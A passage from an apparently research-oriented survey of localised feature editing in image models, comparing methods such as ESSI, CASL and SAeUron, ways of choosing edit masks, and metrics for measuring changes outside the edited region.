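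With automatic strengths, which add almost no computation, ESSI scored 0.833 for removal and 1.994 for insertion. SAeUron scored 0.850 and 2.592 with strengths set the same way, though it still used the number of features from its computationally intensive search. ESSI seems most useful for someone who needs features for hundreds of concepts and can accept weaker edits. For a single edit, generating some extra pictures to find a good strength is probably worthwhile.

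The best block may also be different for stripes than for whole objects. Baker got the best results in down.2.1, which mostly affects composition. In up.0.1, which mostly affects colour and texture, ESSI scored only 0.756 for removal and 1.400 for insertion with searched strengths. All the targets were whole objects, so this isn't strong evidence against using up.0.1 for a surface pattern.

### What the scores miss

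Both scores depend on how a classifier labels the picture. If an edit blurs a horse until the classifier labels it a dog, the horse counts as removed. Cywiński and Deja found the opposite error when they tested prompts designed to bring removed objects back. The classifier often gave the removed object as its label, although the object was still missing from the pictures they inspected. The classifier was close to guessing because there was no clear object to recognise.

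Neither score measures changes to pixels outside the mask. The share of objects kept is computed from other pictures, so an edit could remove a horse and ruin the field behind it without lowering that share. Damage to the field would affect the precision ratio only if it changed the classifier's scores for other objects.

The ratio also doesn't depend on the direction of a change, so an edit that makes a picture look less like a horse can score as well as one that makes it look more like a horse. Nor does it depend on the size of the edit, since changes of 0.04 and 0.02 give the same ratio as changes of 4 and 2. And when a horse replaces a bear, the fall in the "bear" score counts as an unwanted change, even though it is part of the edit.

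Changing the classifier can change which method scores higher. He and colleagues compared CASL with SwiftEdit, an editor that follows text instructions, on adding smiles to faces. With a ResNet-18 classifier, CASL had a ratio of 4.465 and SwiftEdit had 3.359. SwiftEdit scored higher with each of three other classifiers. With VGG16, for example, its ratio was 4.684 and CASL's was 3.628. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without comparing methods on the same pictures with several classifiers.

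### Why CASL did well on faces and badly on objects

CASL learns which features to edit from the pictures they produce. For each concept, it trains a linear map from SAE features z to a change in the activations:

Δh = W_Δ z + b_Δ

The training uses CLIP to push each edited picture in a direction such as from "face" to "smiling face", and penalises changes to the pixels. CASL then picks the feature j with the largest weights in W_Δ and edits each patch by adding that feature's column of W_Δ, multiplied by α · z_j.

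He and colleagues tested this on five facial attributes, with 32 photographs for each. With the ResNet-18 classifier, CASL had a higher precision ratio than all five editing methods they compared it with, ranging from 1.060 for big noses to 4.465 for smiles. In Baker's comparison, CASL's insertion ratio was only 0.510, and its removal score of 0.502 was no better than the score for unedited pictures.

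The two sets of ratios aren't directly comparable, because one counts changes to other facial attributes and the other counts changes to other objects. The models also differed. He and colleagues used diffusion models trained on a single kind of image, such as faces, and edited about 50 denoising steps. Baker used a general text-to-image model with one step, and had to choose some training settings that the original paper doesn't give.

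Another possible reason is that CASL's edit is proportional to z_j, so it can't change a patch where the feature is inactive. A feature related to smiling may be at least slightly active on most faces, but a horse feature will often be inactive in a picture of a bear. In Baker's insertion test at down.2.1 with automatic strengths, CASL's ratio was exactly zero for 13 of the 20 objects, as it would be if the edit had changed nothing. CASL would have the same problem painting stripes on a plain horse, so it seems better suited to adjusting a feature that is already present.

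### What too much strength does

A very strong edit can overwhelm the original activation. Suppose that activation has length 1, the edit adds a perpendicular direction with length α, and the next layer rescales the result to length 1, as many networks do. The original part then shrinks to 1/√(1 + α²) of its length, which is 96% at α = 0.3, 71% at α = 1 and 32% at α = 3. Later layers then have less information about the horse's shape, lighting and position, so the picture may lose these even if the feature direction is correct.

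Increasing the strength also increases the side effects of an imperfect direction, so small errors that are hard to see in a weak edit can become obvious in a strong one. He and colleagues show this with a smile direction from Asyrp, an earlier editing method. Increasing the strength widened the smile but also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender.

In Baker's tests, CASL's automatic search for a strength did not reach its target for any object, so it used the maximum of 192. When Baker edited the middle block to remove objects, the classifier recognised only 51.8% of the pictures of other objects. The FID between edited and unedited pictures was 171.5, compared with 9.9 for ESSI's automatic edits in down.2.1. The edits removed the intended object from only 45.5% of its pictures, so the greater strength had mostly damaged other content.

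Edits that are too weak can also be misleading. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested strengths from 1 to 1,000 and found that 50 worked best for single channels and 500 for SAE features. At a strength of 10, one channel seemed to produce a house, but unrelated channels produced the same shape from the same random seed, so the house came from the seed, not the channel. Trying an unrelated feature with the same seed and strength is a quick way to catch this mistake.

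Strength values don't carry over between methods. He and colleagues chose CASL's strengths mainly by eye, using 128 for smiles and 16 for snow on churches, while Daujotas set feature activations between 20 and 150 when generating pictures with Kandinsky. Xu and colleagues use a relative strength, ρ, which partly avoids this problem. A researcher can start with a small value and raise it until the stripes stop becoming clearer. Beyond that point, more strength may only increase the change outside the region, as it did with the red dress.

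## Choosing the mask

The edits described so far start with an existing mask for the horse's flank. A person can draw the mask, a separate model can produce it, or the researcher can derive it from the network under study. The choice affects which edits are possible and what the researcher can learn from them.

### Drawing the region by hand

In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which a user paints over part of a photograph. A generative model trained to fill in missing parts of images then redraws the painted region to change a classifier's prediction, leaving the other pixels unchanged.

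A person can mark regions that no automatic method would propose. Sobieski and colleagues changed a classifier's prediction from "cat" to "tiger" by editing only the paws, and separately by editing only the snout. Both edits produced tiger colouring. In a photograph of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini was enough to change the prediction to "zucchini". Editing the whole picture would have mixed these changes together.

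The main weaknesses of drawing a mask are that it is slow and hard to repeat exactly. Two people will draw the flank differently, and someone who expects the flank to matter may never try masking the legs.

### Naming an object

A segmentation model takes a photograph and a short phrase and outlines whatever matches the phrase. Sobieski and colleagues used LangSAM, in which a detector finds objects from text and a second model, Segment Anything, traces their outlines. Baker used the newer SAM 3 to outline objects for ESSI.

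These outlines are precise, but they may not match the region the researcher wants. The phrase "horse" selects the head, legs and tail as well as the flank, and may select a second horse. A researcher can fix this by drawing a rough box around the flank and keeping only the part of the outlined area inside the box. An exact outline also prevents changes of shape, such as adding a stiff, upright mane that would extend beyond the original horse.

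The region may also be too large for the editing method. Sobieski and colleagues used a generative model trained on masks covering at most 30% of the image. It also worked with somewhat larger masks, but the team discarded photographs in which the outlined region covered more than 40% of the image.

### Using the feature's own activation map

If the photograph already contains the feature, its activations show roughly where it is. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, made masks this way for features of a robust ResNet-50. They took one channel's grid of activations from just before the network averages over patches, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and enlarged it to the size of the photograph. For patch p, the rescaling is

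m_p = (a_p − min a) / (max a − min a)

where a_p is the channel's activation at that patch, and the minimum and maximum are over all patches in the photograph.

Singla and Feizi didn't apply a threshold, so their masks are soft. Soft masks suited their purpose, which was to add noise to the highlighted areas and measure how much a classifier's accuracy fell. They are less suitable for editing because only the patch with the lowest activation gets a value of exactly 0. If a patch of grass has a value of 0.1 and the researcher uses the mask to blend the edited picture with the original, a tenth of the change to the grass will remain. A threshold would prevent this, for example by setting every value below 0.5 to 0.

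When a photograph had masks for several features, Singla and Feizi combined them by taking the largest value at each pixel. The same rule would work for a group of stripe features. An average would give a low value to any area where only one feature was active.

Singla and Feizi also checked whether a feature's masks highlight the same thing in different photographs. For each of 160 features, they took the 65 photographs of a class that most activated the feature, and showed people the five with the highest activation and the five with the lowest. For 152 features, most people judged that the masks highlighted the same property. Singla and colleagues later ran a similar check on all 5,000 of their class-feature pairs, using 260 photographs for each. The masks passed for 96.48% of the pairs in which the feature belonged to the object, but only 86.83% of those in which the feature was spurious.

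These checks test whether the maps are consistent, not whether their boundaries are accurate. A map that covered only half of the stripes in every photograph would still pass, and Singla and Feizi warn that their masks may not cover a property completely. A map can also cover too much. In one of their examples, the map highlighted both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and Singla and Feizi could tell that the feature responded to the wires only after exaggerating it. An edit confined to this mask could have changed the cougar as well as the wires.

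Activation maps are less reliable in transformers. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* found that the patches that drive a feature often differ from those where it is active. The mask needs to cover the area that drives the feature if the edit changes pixels, but the patches where the feature is active make more sense for adding or removing a feature direction inside the network.

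### The iguana and the school bus

An attribution map estimates how much each part of the image contributes to a feature's activation or a class score. *Feature Accentuation* uses the map as an opacity mask. After optimising the whole picture, it shows the new version where the attribution is high and the original where it is low:

x_shown = m ⊙ x_edited + (1 − m) ⊙ x_0

A photograph of an iguana shows why this step is useful. "School bus" was one of the class scores that the photograph lowered most in InceptionV1. When the optimiser raised that score anyway, it added features of a school bus to the picture, which a viewer might mistake for something the network had detected in the iguana. A viewer could also make the reverse mistake, because a picture that already contains a very strong version of the feature may hardly change.

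The opacity mask helps only if its values mean the same thing in different photographs, but researchers usually rescale each attribution map separately to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose attributions to "banana" are between 8 and 10 in a picture full of bananas, and between 0 and 0.02 in a picture of an iguana. After rescaling, some of the bananas become transparent, and any part of the iguana picture with an attribution of 0.02 becomes fully opaque.

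*Feature Accentuation* instead normalises attributions using values from a large set of natural images. A simple way is to divide each attribution by a high value from that set and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect when that value is 10.

| Picture | Attributions | Opacity, each picture rescaled separately | Opacity, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 8 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
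| Iguana | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.002 |

On the common scale, a feature can cover the whole picture or none of it. The "school bus" edit to the iguana would be almost invisible, which is right if the goal is to show what the network detected.

Singla and Feizi's masks use activation maps that are rescaled separately for each image. This mostly works because they include only photographs that activate the feature strongly. In a photograph of a brown horse, the stripes activation is close to zero everywhere, so separate rescaling would turn tiny differences into an arbitrary region, and a common scale would give an empty mask. An activation map can therefore guide the removal of a feature, but it can't show where to add one that is absent.

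Blending also changes the picture after the optimisation has finished, so the blended picture may activate the feature much less than the optimised one did. The researcher should run the blended picture through the network before reporting an activation.

### Turning scattered attributions into a region

Thresholding a map of individual pixel scores often gives scattered dots. For example, Sobieski and colleagues explained a "squirrel" prediction using Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The 5% of pixels with the highest attributions were spread widely over the picture.

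They divided the photograph into squares 16 pixels wide, added up the absolute attributions in each square, and kept the highest-scoring squares until these covered 5% of the picture. The resulting region covered only the squirrel's head. The sum favours squares with many important pixels over squares with one isolated peak. Taking absolute values counts evidence against "squirrel" as much as evidence for it, which is sensible for finding places where an edit could affect the score.

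This method fixes the region's area in advance. If the chosen area is 5% of the image and the important object covers 12%, the mask will leave out more than half of the object.

### Letting a first edit find the region

Gradients can show where to add a feature that the image lacks, because they measure how the score would respond to a change. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* runs the optimisation twice and uses the gradients from the first run, of at most 25 steps, to make the mask for the second. The method sums the gradients, smooths them with a Gaussian filter and normalises them. It then sets values below 0.5 to 0 and keeps the others as a soft mask.

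The researchers compared several masks on 100 pictures of zebras and sorrels. All the edits in the table change the compressed image and differ only in the mask.

| Source of the mask | FID (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 70.1 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients on the pixels | 60.2 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients on the compressed image | 48.8 | 0.80 | 98% |
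| Gradients from one step of the first run | 45.7 | 0.78 | 98% |
| Gradients from the whole first run | 48.6 | 0.81 | 99% |

Calculating the gradients on the compressed image, where the edit takes place, made a large difference. The number of steps mattered very little, since a single step gave almost the same results as the full first run. With only 100 pictures, the small differences among the last three rows could be chance.

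The pixel mask failed to localise the edit. The paper suggests that summing attributions over squares, as Sobieski and colleagues do, might have fixed this, but it uses a threshold on the normalised values instead so that the region can vary in size. The threshold needs adjusting for different kinds of picture, and the researchers raised it to 0.7 for photographs of birds.

They also compared the accumulated gradients with eight attribution methods. The test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the effect on the classifier, and lower scores are better. Accumulated gradients scored best on zebras and sorrels, at 0.05, with the next method at 0.07. On birds the method came third, at 48.09, behind scores of 41.61 and 45.95.

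If the classifier associates zebras with dry grass, some of the largest gradients in the first run may be on the grass, and the mask will then let the second run repaint it. This typical failure could help expose the association, but it won't produce a clean edit of the horse.

An earlier method, from *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues, 2020), used gradients to stop an optimiser from spreading an object over the whole picture. It generated pictures from noise by raising a class score. For "Madagascar cat", two cats were visible after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. The optimiser could raise the score by adding another cat instead of improving the first one.

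Addepalli and colleagues used accumulated gradients to give each pixel its own step size, so that important areas developed faster. After 500 steps, they found the circle with the largest total step size and developed the picture again, starting from that circle. The new circle's radius grew from 1 to 150 pixels over 150 steps, so a single object could grow outwards. They show examples of single objects but don't report how often the method worked. Their pictures started from noise, so a photograph might need a different schedule.

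### Comparing two prompts

With a text-to-image model, a researcher can also find the region by describing the picture before and after the edit. Goncharova, Ivanova and Alanov (2026), in *Inject Where It Matters*, use this approach with FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 57 transformer blocks. For example, the source prompt might be "a brown horse in a field" and the target prompt "a striped horse in a field".

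The method first converts the photograph to noise in small steps. At matching points in this process, it runs the model on the same noisy image with each prompt and measures how much the activations differ at patch p:

d_p = (1/D) · ‖h_p(target) − h_p(source)‖²

Here h_p is the activation at the patch and D is the number of values in it. The 20% of patches with the largest differences get a mask value of 1. While the model generates the new picture, those patches keep the activations from the target prompt, and the method copies the original photograph's activations into the rest. The method makes a new mask for every edited block and every step at which it copies activations. DiffEdit, an earlier method, compares the noise that a model predicts under the two prompts and uses one mask throughout.

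Goncharova and colleagues compared changing masks with fixed ones on 140 pictures. CLIPScore measures how well the whole picture matches the target prompt.

| Mask | Steps with copying | CLIPScore (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower means less change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed for each block and step | 5 | 26.64 | 0.450 |
| Fixed for each picture | 5 | 26.36 | 0.446 |
| Recomputed for each block and step | 10 | 25.79 | 0.301 |
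| Fixed for each picture | 10 | 25.96 | 0.329 |

Neither mask was better on both measures. With 5 steps, recomputing the mask improved the match to the prompt but changed the picture slightly more. With 10 steps, recomputing it weakened the match but changed the picture less. Random masks of the same size, tested with 5 steps, scored 25.70 for prompt match and 0.402 for change to the picture, so they gave a weaker edit and changed the picture less. That comparison is uncertain because the runs with random masks also stored the original activations differently.

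The size of the mask had a much larger effect. Raising the share of patches that follow the target prompt from 5% to 80% increased CLIPScore from 25.74 to 27.31 and LPIPS from 0.403 to 0.618. Both measures cover the whole picture, so they can't show whether the mask was in the right place.

A mask that always covers 20% of the image will often be the wrong size. If a horse's flank covers 12% of the image, the mask also allows changes to at least 8% of the image outside the flank. If a horse fills 40% of the image, the method restores the original activations over at least half of the horse, and the stripes may stop partway along its body.

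### Optimising the mask itself

The mask can also be the thing that the computer optimises. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for a small part of an image that strongly affects a classifier's answer. One version of their method finds a region that is enough to support the answer on its own:

m* = argmax_m [ s( m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ u ) − λ Σ_i m_i ]

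As in the earlier deletion tests, a filler u replaces the photograph x where the mask is 0. The first term is the class score s for this mixture, so it rewards a region sufficient for a high score. The second term adds up the mask values, so it rewards a small region. To study a feature instead of a class, a researcher can replace s with the feature's activation.

The chosen mask depends on λ. Suppose the zebra's head covers 10% of the picture and gives a score of 0.7, while the head and flank together cover 22% and give 0.9. With λ = 1, the head has a value of 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60 and the larger region has a value of 0.9 − 0.22 = 0.68, so the method keeps the head and flank. With λ = 2, the values are 0.50 and 0.46, so it keeps only the head.

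Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this trade-off by fixing the area. For each area a, they find the mask m_a of that size with the highest score. They then choose the smallest area whose score reaches a set level s_0:

a* = min { a : s( m_a ⊙ x + (1 − m_a) ⊙ u ) ≥ s_0 }

In the zebra example, the mask covers the head when the required score is 0.65, and the head and flank when it is 0.85. The researcher still has to choose a number, but a required score is easier to interpret than λ.

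The other version of the 2017 method looks for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. The two versions can give very different masks. In a picture with two zebras, one zebra may be enough to support the answer, so the first version can leave the other out of its mask, while the second has to include both. The second version is better for weakening stripes, because any stripes outside the mask would remain.

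An unrestricted mask can act as an adversarial pattern, changing the score through scattered tiny holes without removing anything recognisable. Fong and Vedaldi reduce this risk by optimising a coarse mask, penalising sharp differences between neighbouring values, and shifting the image randomly. Even a smooth mask can only locate evidence already in the photograph, so it won't show where to add stripes to a brown horse.

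### Converting pixels to patches

An outline has a value for every pixel, but an edit to activations needs one value for each patch. A common rule is majority vote, which sets a patch to 1 if more than half of its pixels are inside the outline and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose the image is divided into a 7 × 7 grid of patches 32 pixels wide, and the 100-by-60 flank runs from pixel 70 to 170 horizontally and from 74 to 134 vertically. The table shows how much of each patch the flank covers.

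| Pixels down | 64–96 across | 96–128 across | 128–160 across | 160–192 across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64–96 | 56% | 69% | 69% | 21% |
| 96–128 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| 128–160 | 15% | 19% | 19% | 6% |

Six patches pass, and together they have almost the same area as the flank. But if the horse stood 7 pixels lower, the flank would cover at most 47% of any patch in the top row and 41% of any patch in the bottom row. Only three patches would pass, and the edit would cover about half the intended area.

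Majority vote can miss a thin object completely. If patches are 32 pixels wide, a tail 10 pixels wide that hangs straight down fills at most 10/32, or 31%, of any patch, so the mask is empty however long the tail is. With patches 16 pixels wide, the tail fills up to 63% of a patch if it lies within one column. If it straddles two columns equally, it fills at most 31% of each patch, and the mask is still empty.

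Setting a patch to 1 if it contains any part of the object would keep the tail in the mask, but the flank in the table would then take up 12 patches, twice its real area. The mask value could instead be the share of the patch that the object covers. The total then matches the object's area exactly, and the tail gets values of up to 0.31. The edit to the tail would be weak, though, and would also affect the grass in those patches. Whatever the rule, it is worth displaying the converted mask over the photograph before running the edit.

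Methods that edit a compressed image need the same conversion, but on a finer grid. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) rescales a binary mask to the size of the compressed image, copies it to every channel, and then combines the altered foreground with the fixed background on that grid. In Stable Diffusion, each cell of the compressed image is 8 image pixels wide, so a vertical tail 10 pixels wide always covers more than half the width of at least one column of cells.

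### Hard and soft edges

A hard mask sets a clear boundary around the pixels that may change, while a soft mask makes the transition gradual, which can hide a seam but makes the region less definite. If a soft edge extends 10 pixels beyond the 100-by-60 flank on every side, the area that can change grows from 6,000 pixels to as many as 9,600. Fading the mask inwards from the outline avoids this but weakens the edit near the edge of the flank.

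The effect of a fractional mask value depends on how the method uses the mask. In blending, it limits the total change. If a pixel has an original value of 0.4 and an edited value of 0.8, a mask value of 0.5 gives 0.6. When the mask multiplies the gradient, the same value only slows the change.

A mask value of 0.5 halves the strength of an activation edit at that patch. The visible effect may be much less than half as strong, because later layers can suppress a weak signal. A soft mask could therefore produce stripes that stop well inside the intended boundary.

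### When the studied network chooses the region

Using a classifier's own gradients to choose the region creates circularity. Suppose a researcher uses the gradients to find where an edit would raise the "zebra" score most, and editing that area changes the prediction to "zebra". The change isn't independent evidence that the area matters, because the researcher selected the area for its effect on the score.

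Sobieski and colleagues tested regions from three sources, which gives some idea of how much the choice of region matters. The table shows their results for changing zebras to sorrels and sorrels to zebras. The random masks are irregular shapes that they assigned to photographs without considering the animal or the classifier.

| Source of the region | Share of the picture | FID (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) | Predictions changed |
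|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's attributions | 10% | 8.0 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| Classifier's attributions | 20% | 9.5 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Classifier's attributions | 30% | 13.0 | 0.70 | 99.7% |
| LangSAM outline | Up to 40% | 32.8 | 0.74 | 98.9% |
| Random mask | 10–20% | 6.7 | 0.85 | 87.6% |
| Random mask | 20–30% | 7.8 | 0.53 | 92.2% |

Editing random regions changed the prediction in about nine out of ten pictures, and in at least 96.6% in the paper's two other tasks, one with cheetahs and cougars and the other with two breeds of cat. A changed prediction is therefore weak evidence that a region is important, even when the region came from an independent source. FID scores don't reliably show a region's importance either, because masks that leave more of the original pixels in place tend to score better.

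A fairer test would compare the chosen region with several others of the same area, using the same edit strength and number of steps. If editing the flank raises the zebra score by 4 and editing equally large areas elsewhere raises it by about 1, the flank probably matters more. If editing the other areas also raises it by 4, the location makes very little difference.

Taking the mask from a different network also reduces the circularity. Singla and Feizi made their masks with a robust ResNet-50 and used them to test standard classifiers. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to areas such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. They found similar trends across classes after making the average amount of noise similar for different features. The two networks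 may share some weaknesses, but the masks that revealed the standard network's dependence on water were made without using that network.

An opacity mask made from the network's own attributions is a reasonable choice for studying what the network detected in a region. Circularity matters less here than it would for testing whether the region was important. But the unchanged background in the resulting picture isn't evidence that the feature ignores the background, because the mask would have hidden any changes there.

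The rest of the photograph can affect the result of an edit even when the region is chosen independently. If a horse is standing on dry savannah, the background may already have raised the zebra score enough that a few faint stripes change the prediction. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations don't reveal how interactions between objects affect the decision. Repeating the same flank edit with the horse on grass, on sand and in a stable would show how much the result depends on the setting.

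## Changes outside the region, and how they are measured and reduced

The effect of an edit to a horse depends on the horse's surroundings, and the edit also affects them. The mask sets where the researcher makes a change, but the network's layers then mix information across the mask's border. In a generator, the effects can appear anywhere in the final image.

### How a change crosses the border

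For a row of four pixels with values (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), a layer that averages each pixel with its two neighbours gives a response of (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3, or 0.367, at the second position. If the mask allows changes only to the third pixel and the researcher raises it to 0.7, the response at the second position rises to 0.433, although the second pixel is still 0.4. A second averaging layer would pass a third of that rise on to the first position.

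When a researcher edits pixels under a hard mask, this spread affects only the representation. If the researcher instead edits a generator's activations, later layers turn them into pixels, so the grass beside the flank can change too. The change can spread further on a coarser grid. A single filter three cells wide can carry it one cell past the border, which is 64 pixels if the grid has 8 cells across a picture 512 pixels wide, but only one pixel at full resolution.

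In the transformer blocks that Surkov and colleagues edited, attention passes information between all positions in the image, so adding stripes to an animal's flank in one block can alter the sky in the next. Edits in late blocks have fewer layers left in which to spread, which probably helps explain why local edits in up.0.1, the block for colour and texture, mostly left the surroundings unchanged.

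The text prompt can also undo an edit. If a researcher suppresses a horse in one of SDXL Turbo's transformer blocks, the other ten still receive the word "horse" and may draw the animal again. If the edit suppresses the horse only inside a mask, these blocks can still draw it outside the mask. That would explain why a deleted object sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the tests by Surkov and colleagues.

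Editors that compare two prompts can change areas outside the region in a less obvious way. FlowEdit runs a model with a source prompt that describes the photograph and a target prompt that describes the desired result. The model predicts a velocity for each prompt, which is the direction to move the noisy image next, and FlowEdit moves the picture along the difference between the two velocities. *DecFlowEdit* (2026) traces some of the unwanted change to classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates each prompt's effect. Suppose both prompts give the same direction d for a patch of sky, but the guidance scale is 2 for the source and 6 for the target. The difference is 6d − 2d = 4d, so the sky changes even though the direction is the same for both prompts. This contribution disappears when the scales are equal.

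### What the damage looks like

A seam is often the easiest artefact to notice. In *MaskFlow*, Xu, Yong and colleagues (2026) explain that when a model generates the masked region independently, the region's style can differ from the rest of the picture and leave a visible line where the two meet.

Light and shadow cause errors farther from the border. If a researcher removes a horse or replaces it with a taller animal, the horse's shadow stays on the grass unless the mask includes it. Inside the mask, new white stripes may be equally bright on the sunlit and shaded parts of the flank, because a feature direction for stripes needn't contain information about where the sun is.

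Some edits repeat the same small pattern. An activation edit adds the same vector at every masked patch, so any variation between patches must come from the generator's later layers. Pixel optimisation can have the same result, because repeating a pattern that strongly activates the feature is an easy way to raise the feature's average activation over the region.

A mask can also cut an object off. If a researcher adds a feature for a zebra's head but the mask ends halfway along the animal's neck, the optimiser may raise the activation by producing only part of the zebra, with the original background starting at the mask's edge. A larger mask can help, but more of the original photograph may then change.

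Some edits are impossible or look wrong if nothing outside the region may change. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, note that a mouth can hardly open while the chin stays still, and that fixed eyebrows limit how large the eyes can become. Painting stripes on a horse's flank is easier, because the coat can change without the rest of the body moving.

### Features without a location

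Time of day, weather and artistic style affect the whole image, so no mask can confine a change in them to one region without making that region inconsistent with the rest of the image. Time of day, for example, affects the colour of the sky, the length of shadows and the light on every surface. If a researcher strengthens a "sunset" feature only on the flank, the best possible result is an orange flank in a field at noon.

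Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024) separated such features from local ones in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*. They studied diffusion models trained on faces, churches and painted portraits. For each region i, such as the eyes or mouth, they estimated the Jacobian J_i, a matrix that records how much each pixel in the region would change for a small change in each activation at the middle of the U-Net. They then split each matrix into two parts:

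J_i ≈ C_i + A_i

The joint part C_i uses directions that all the regions share, and moving along them changes the whole picture, for example by altering a person's apparent gender. The individual part A_i uses directions perpendicular to the shared ones, and moving along these mainly affects region i. Without this split, an edit to one person's lips also altered his glasses and the colour of his cheeks, and an edit to a church window altered the building behind it.

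Kouzelis and colleagues got the best local edits by keeping 30 joint directions and only 5 individual ones per region. They expected this because they thought images would vary in more global ways than local ones. A direction chosen for its strong effect on one region, such as the flank, may therefore well affect the rest of the image too.

A researcher can check for this before choosing a mask by looking at where the feature is active in ordinary photographs. If "sunset" is active in nearly every patch of the photographs where it appears, it makes more sense to edit the whole picture or look for a narrower feature, such as warm light on fur.

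### Measuring what changed

The simplest measure of outside change is the average squared difference between the original picture x and the edited picture x′ at pixels outside the mask:

D_out = ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (x′ − x)‖² / N_out

Here N_out is the number of pixel values outside the region. If 100 outside values each change by 0.1, D_out is 0.01. D_out is also 0.01 if one of them changes by 1 and the others stay the same, though one bright dot looks very different from a slight overall brightening. The measurement also depends on exactly where the border is drawn. When Zhu, Feng and colleagues measured edits that close a person's eyes, they excluded the eyes and the area around them from the measurement. This is reasonable for eyelids, but it also excludes the strip where leakage is most likely.

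Kouzelis and colleagues divide the outside change by the inside change and average over pictures. For one picture, the region of interest ratio (ROIR) is

ROIR = ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (x′ − x)‖ / ‖m ⊙ (x′ − x)‖

A lower ratio means a more local edit. Unlike D_out, the ratio does not favour an edit that changes nothing, but it can favour a stronger edit that does more damage to the background. For example, an edit with an outside change of 2 and an inside change of 8 has a ratio of 0.25, while a stronger edit with changes of 3 and 16 has a better ratio of 0.19.

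Pixel differences also understate a faint seam, which changes few values but can be easy to see. LPIPS, the perceptual distance used in several of the tests above, suits such cases better. Another common measure, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Either can measure change outside the mask if the researcher first gives both pictures the same content inside it. Many papers instead compute them over the whole picture, which counts the intended edit as damage.

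To find out whether the edit worked, the researcher needs the change in the target feature inside the region. With a_p and a′_p for the activations at patch p before and after the edit, this is

Δ_in = Σ_p m_p (a′_p − a_p) · v / Σ_p m_p

The corresponding measure for some other feature with direction v_k, outside the region, is

Δ_k,out = Σ_p (1 − m_p) |(a′_p − a_p) · v_k| / Σ_p (1 − m_p)

The absolute value keeps a rise at one patch from cancelling a fall at another. Even when the pixels outside the mask are identical, Δ_k,out is usually above zero, for the same reason that the second response rose in the four-pixel example. A researcher who reports only Δ_k,out may wrongly conclude that the generator changed the image outside the mask.

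Features without a location have to be tested on the whole picture. When Baker removed one kind of object, a second classifier checked whether pictures of other objects still had the right artistic style. When edit strengths were chosen by generating and checking pictures, the classifier recognised the style in 98.5% of these pictures after ESSI's edits and 96.9% after SAeUron's. After CASL's edits to the middle block, with strengths set automatically, it recognised the style in 49.7%. These pictures didn't contain the target object, so the fall is a side effect of the edit.

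A measure of change outside the region means little without a measure of the intended change inside it, because an unedited image would score perfectly. To compare methods fairly, researchers can increase the strength of each method in steps and plot outside change against inside change, so that readers can compare the methods at the same visible effect. Running each method once at zero strength also helps, because an inversion or a decoder may alter the background before any editing begins.

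### Putting the original back

Copying the original background into the finished picture reduces D_out to zero, but it leaves any seam in place. Blended Diffusion, an editor from 2022, copies the background back during generation:

x_t ← m ⊙ x_t(edited) + (1 − m) ⊙ x_t(original)

Here x_t(original) is the photograph with as much noise as the edited image has at step t. Each later step starts with the correct surroundings, so the model can adjust the flank to suit them. Many generators do this on a compressed image. Their decoder also has receptive fields that cross the border, and compression loses some detail, so a researcher who needs the pixels outside the region to be identical has to copy them from the photograph again at the end.

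*SAM-Flow* (2026) applies the same idea to editing with two prompts. It uses the difference between the velocities to make a candidate for the next step, then resets everything outside the editable region to the source image's compressed values. Without this reset, the background would drift as it does in FlowEdit.

Resetting parts of the image also requires a way to choose them. *DecFlowEdit* first compares the velocities for the two prompts without guidance, which keeps the differences better confined to the object, and then uses the resulting map to weight the guided edit. In its example, a goat becomes a horse and the cat beside it stays the same. *Follow-Your-Shape* (2025) compares the full sequence of noisy images produced while inverting the photograph with the sequence produced while editing it. Its map has values near 1 where the two sequences move far apart, and should have values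 near 0 in the background. Like a mask made from a classifier's gradients, both maps can include dry grass if the model associates it with zebras.

### Removing the seam

Poisson editing, a method from 2003, joins two pictures by keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixel values. Suppose a mask covers the middle three pixels in a row of five, the two outer pixels are 0.5 in the original, and the edited picture is brighter everywhere.

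| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Edited picture | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Middle copied into the original | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Poisson editing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 |

Copying leaves a jump of 0.2 at each end of the region. Poisson editing removes the jumps and keeps the pale spot in the middle, but it makes the whole region 0.2 darker than in the edited picture. This undoes part of the edit if the researcher wanted a paler flank.

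*MaskFlow* reduces this problem by also holding the region close to its edited colours. It looks for the blended image z that minimises

Σ_p [ m̃_p ‖∇z_p − ∇y_p‖² + m̃_p ‖z_p − y_p‖² + (1 − m̃_p) ‖z_p − x_p‖² ]

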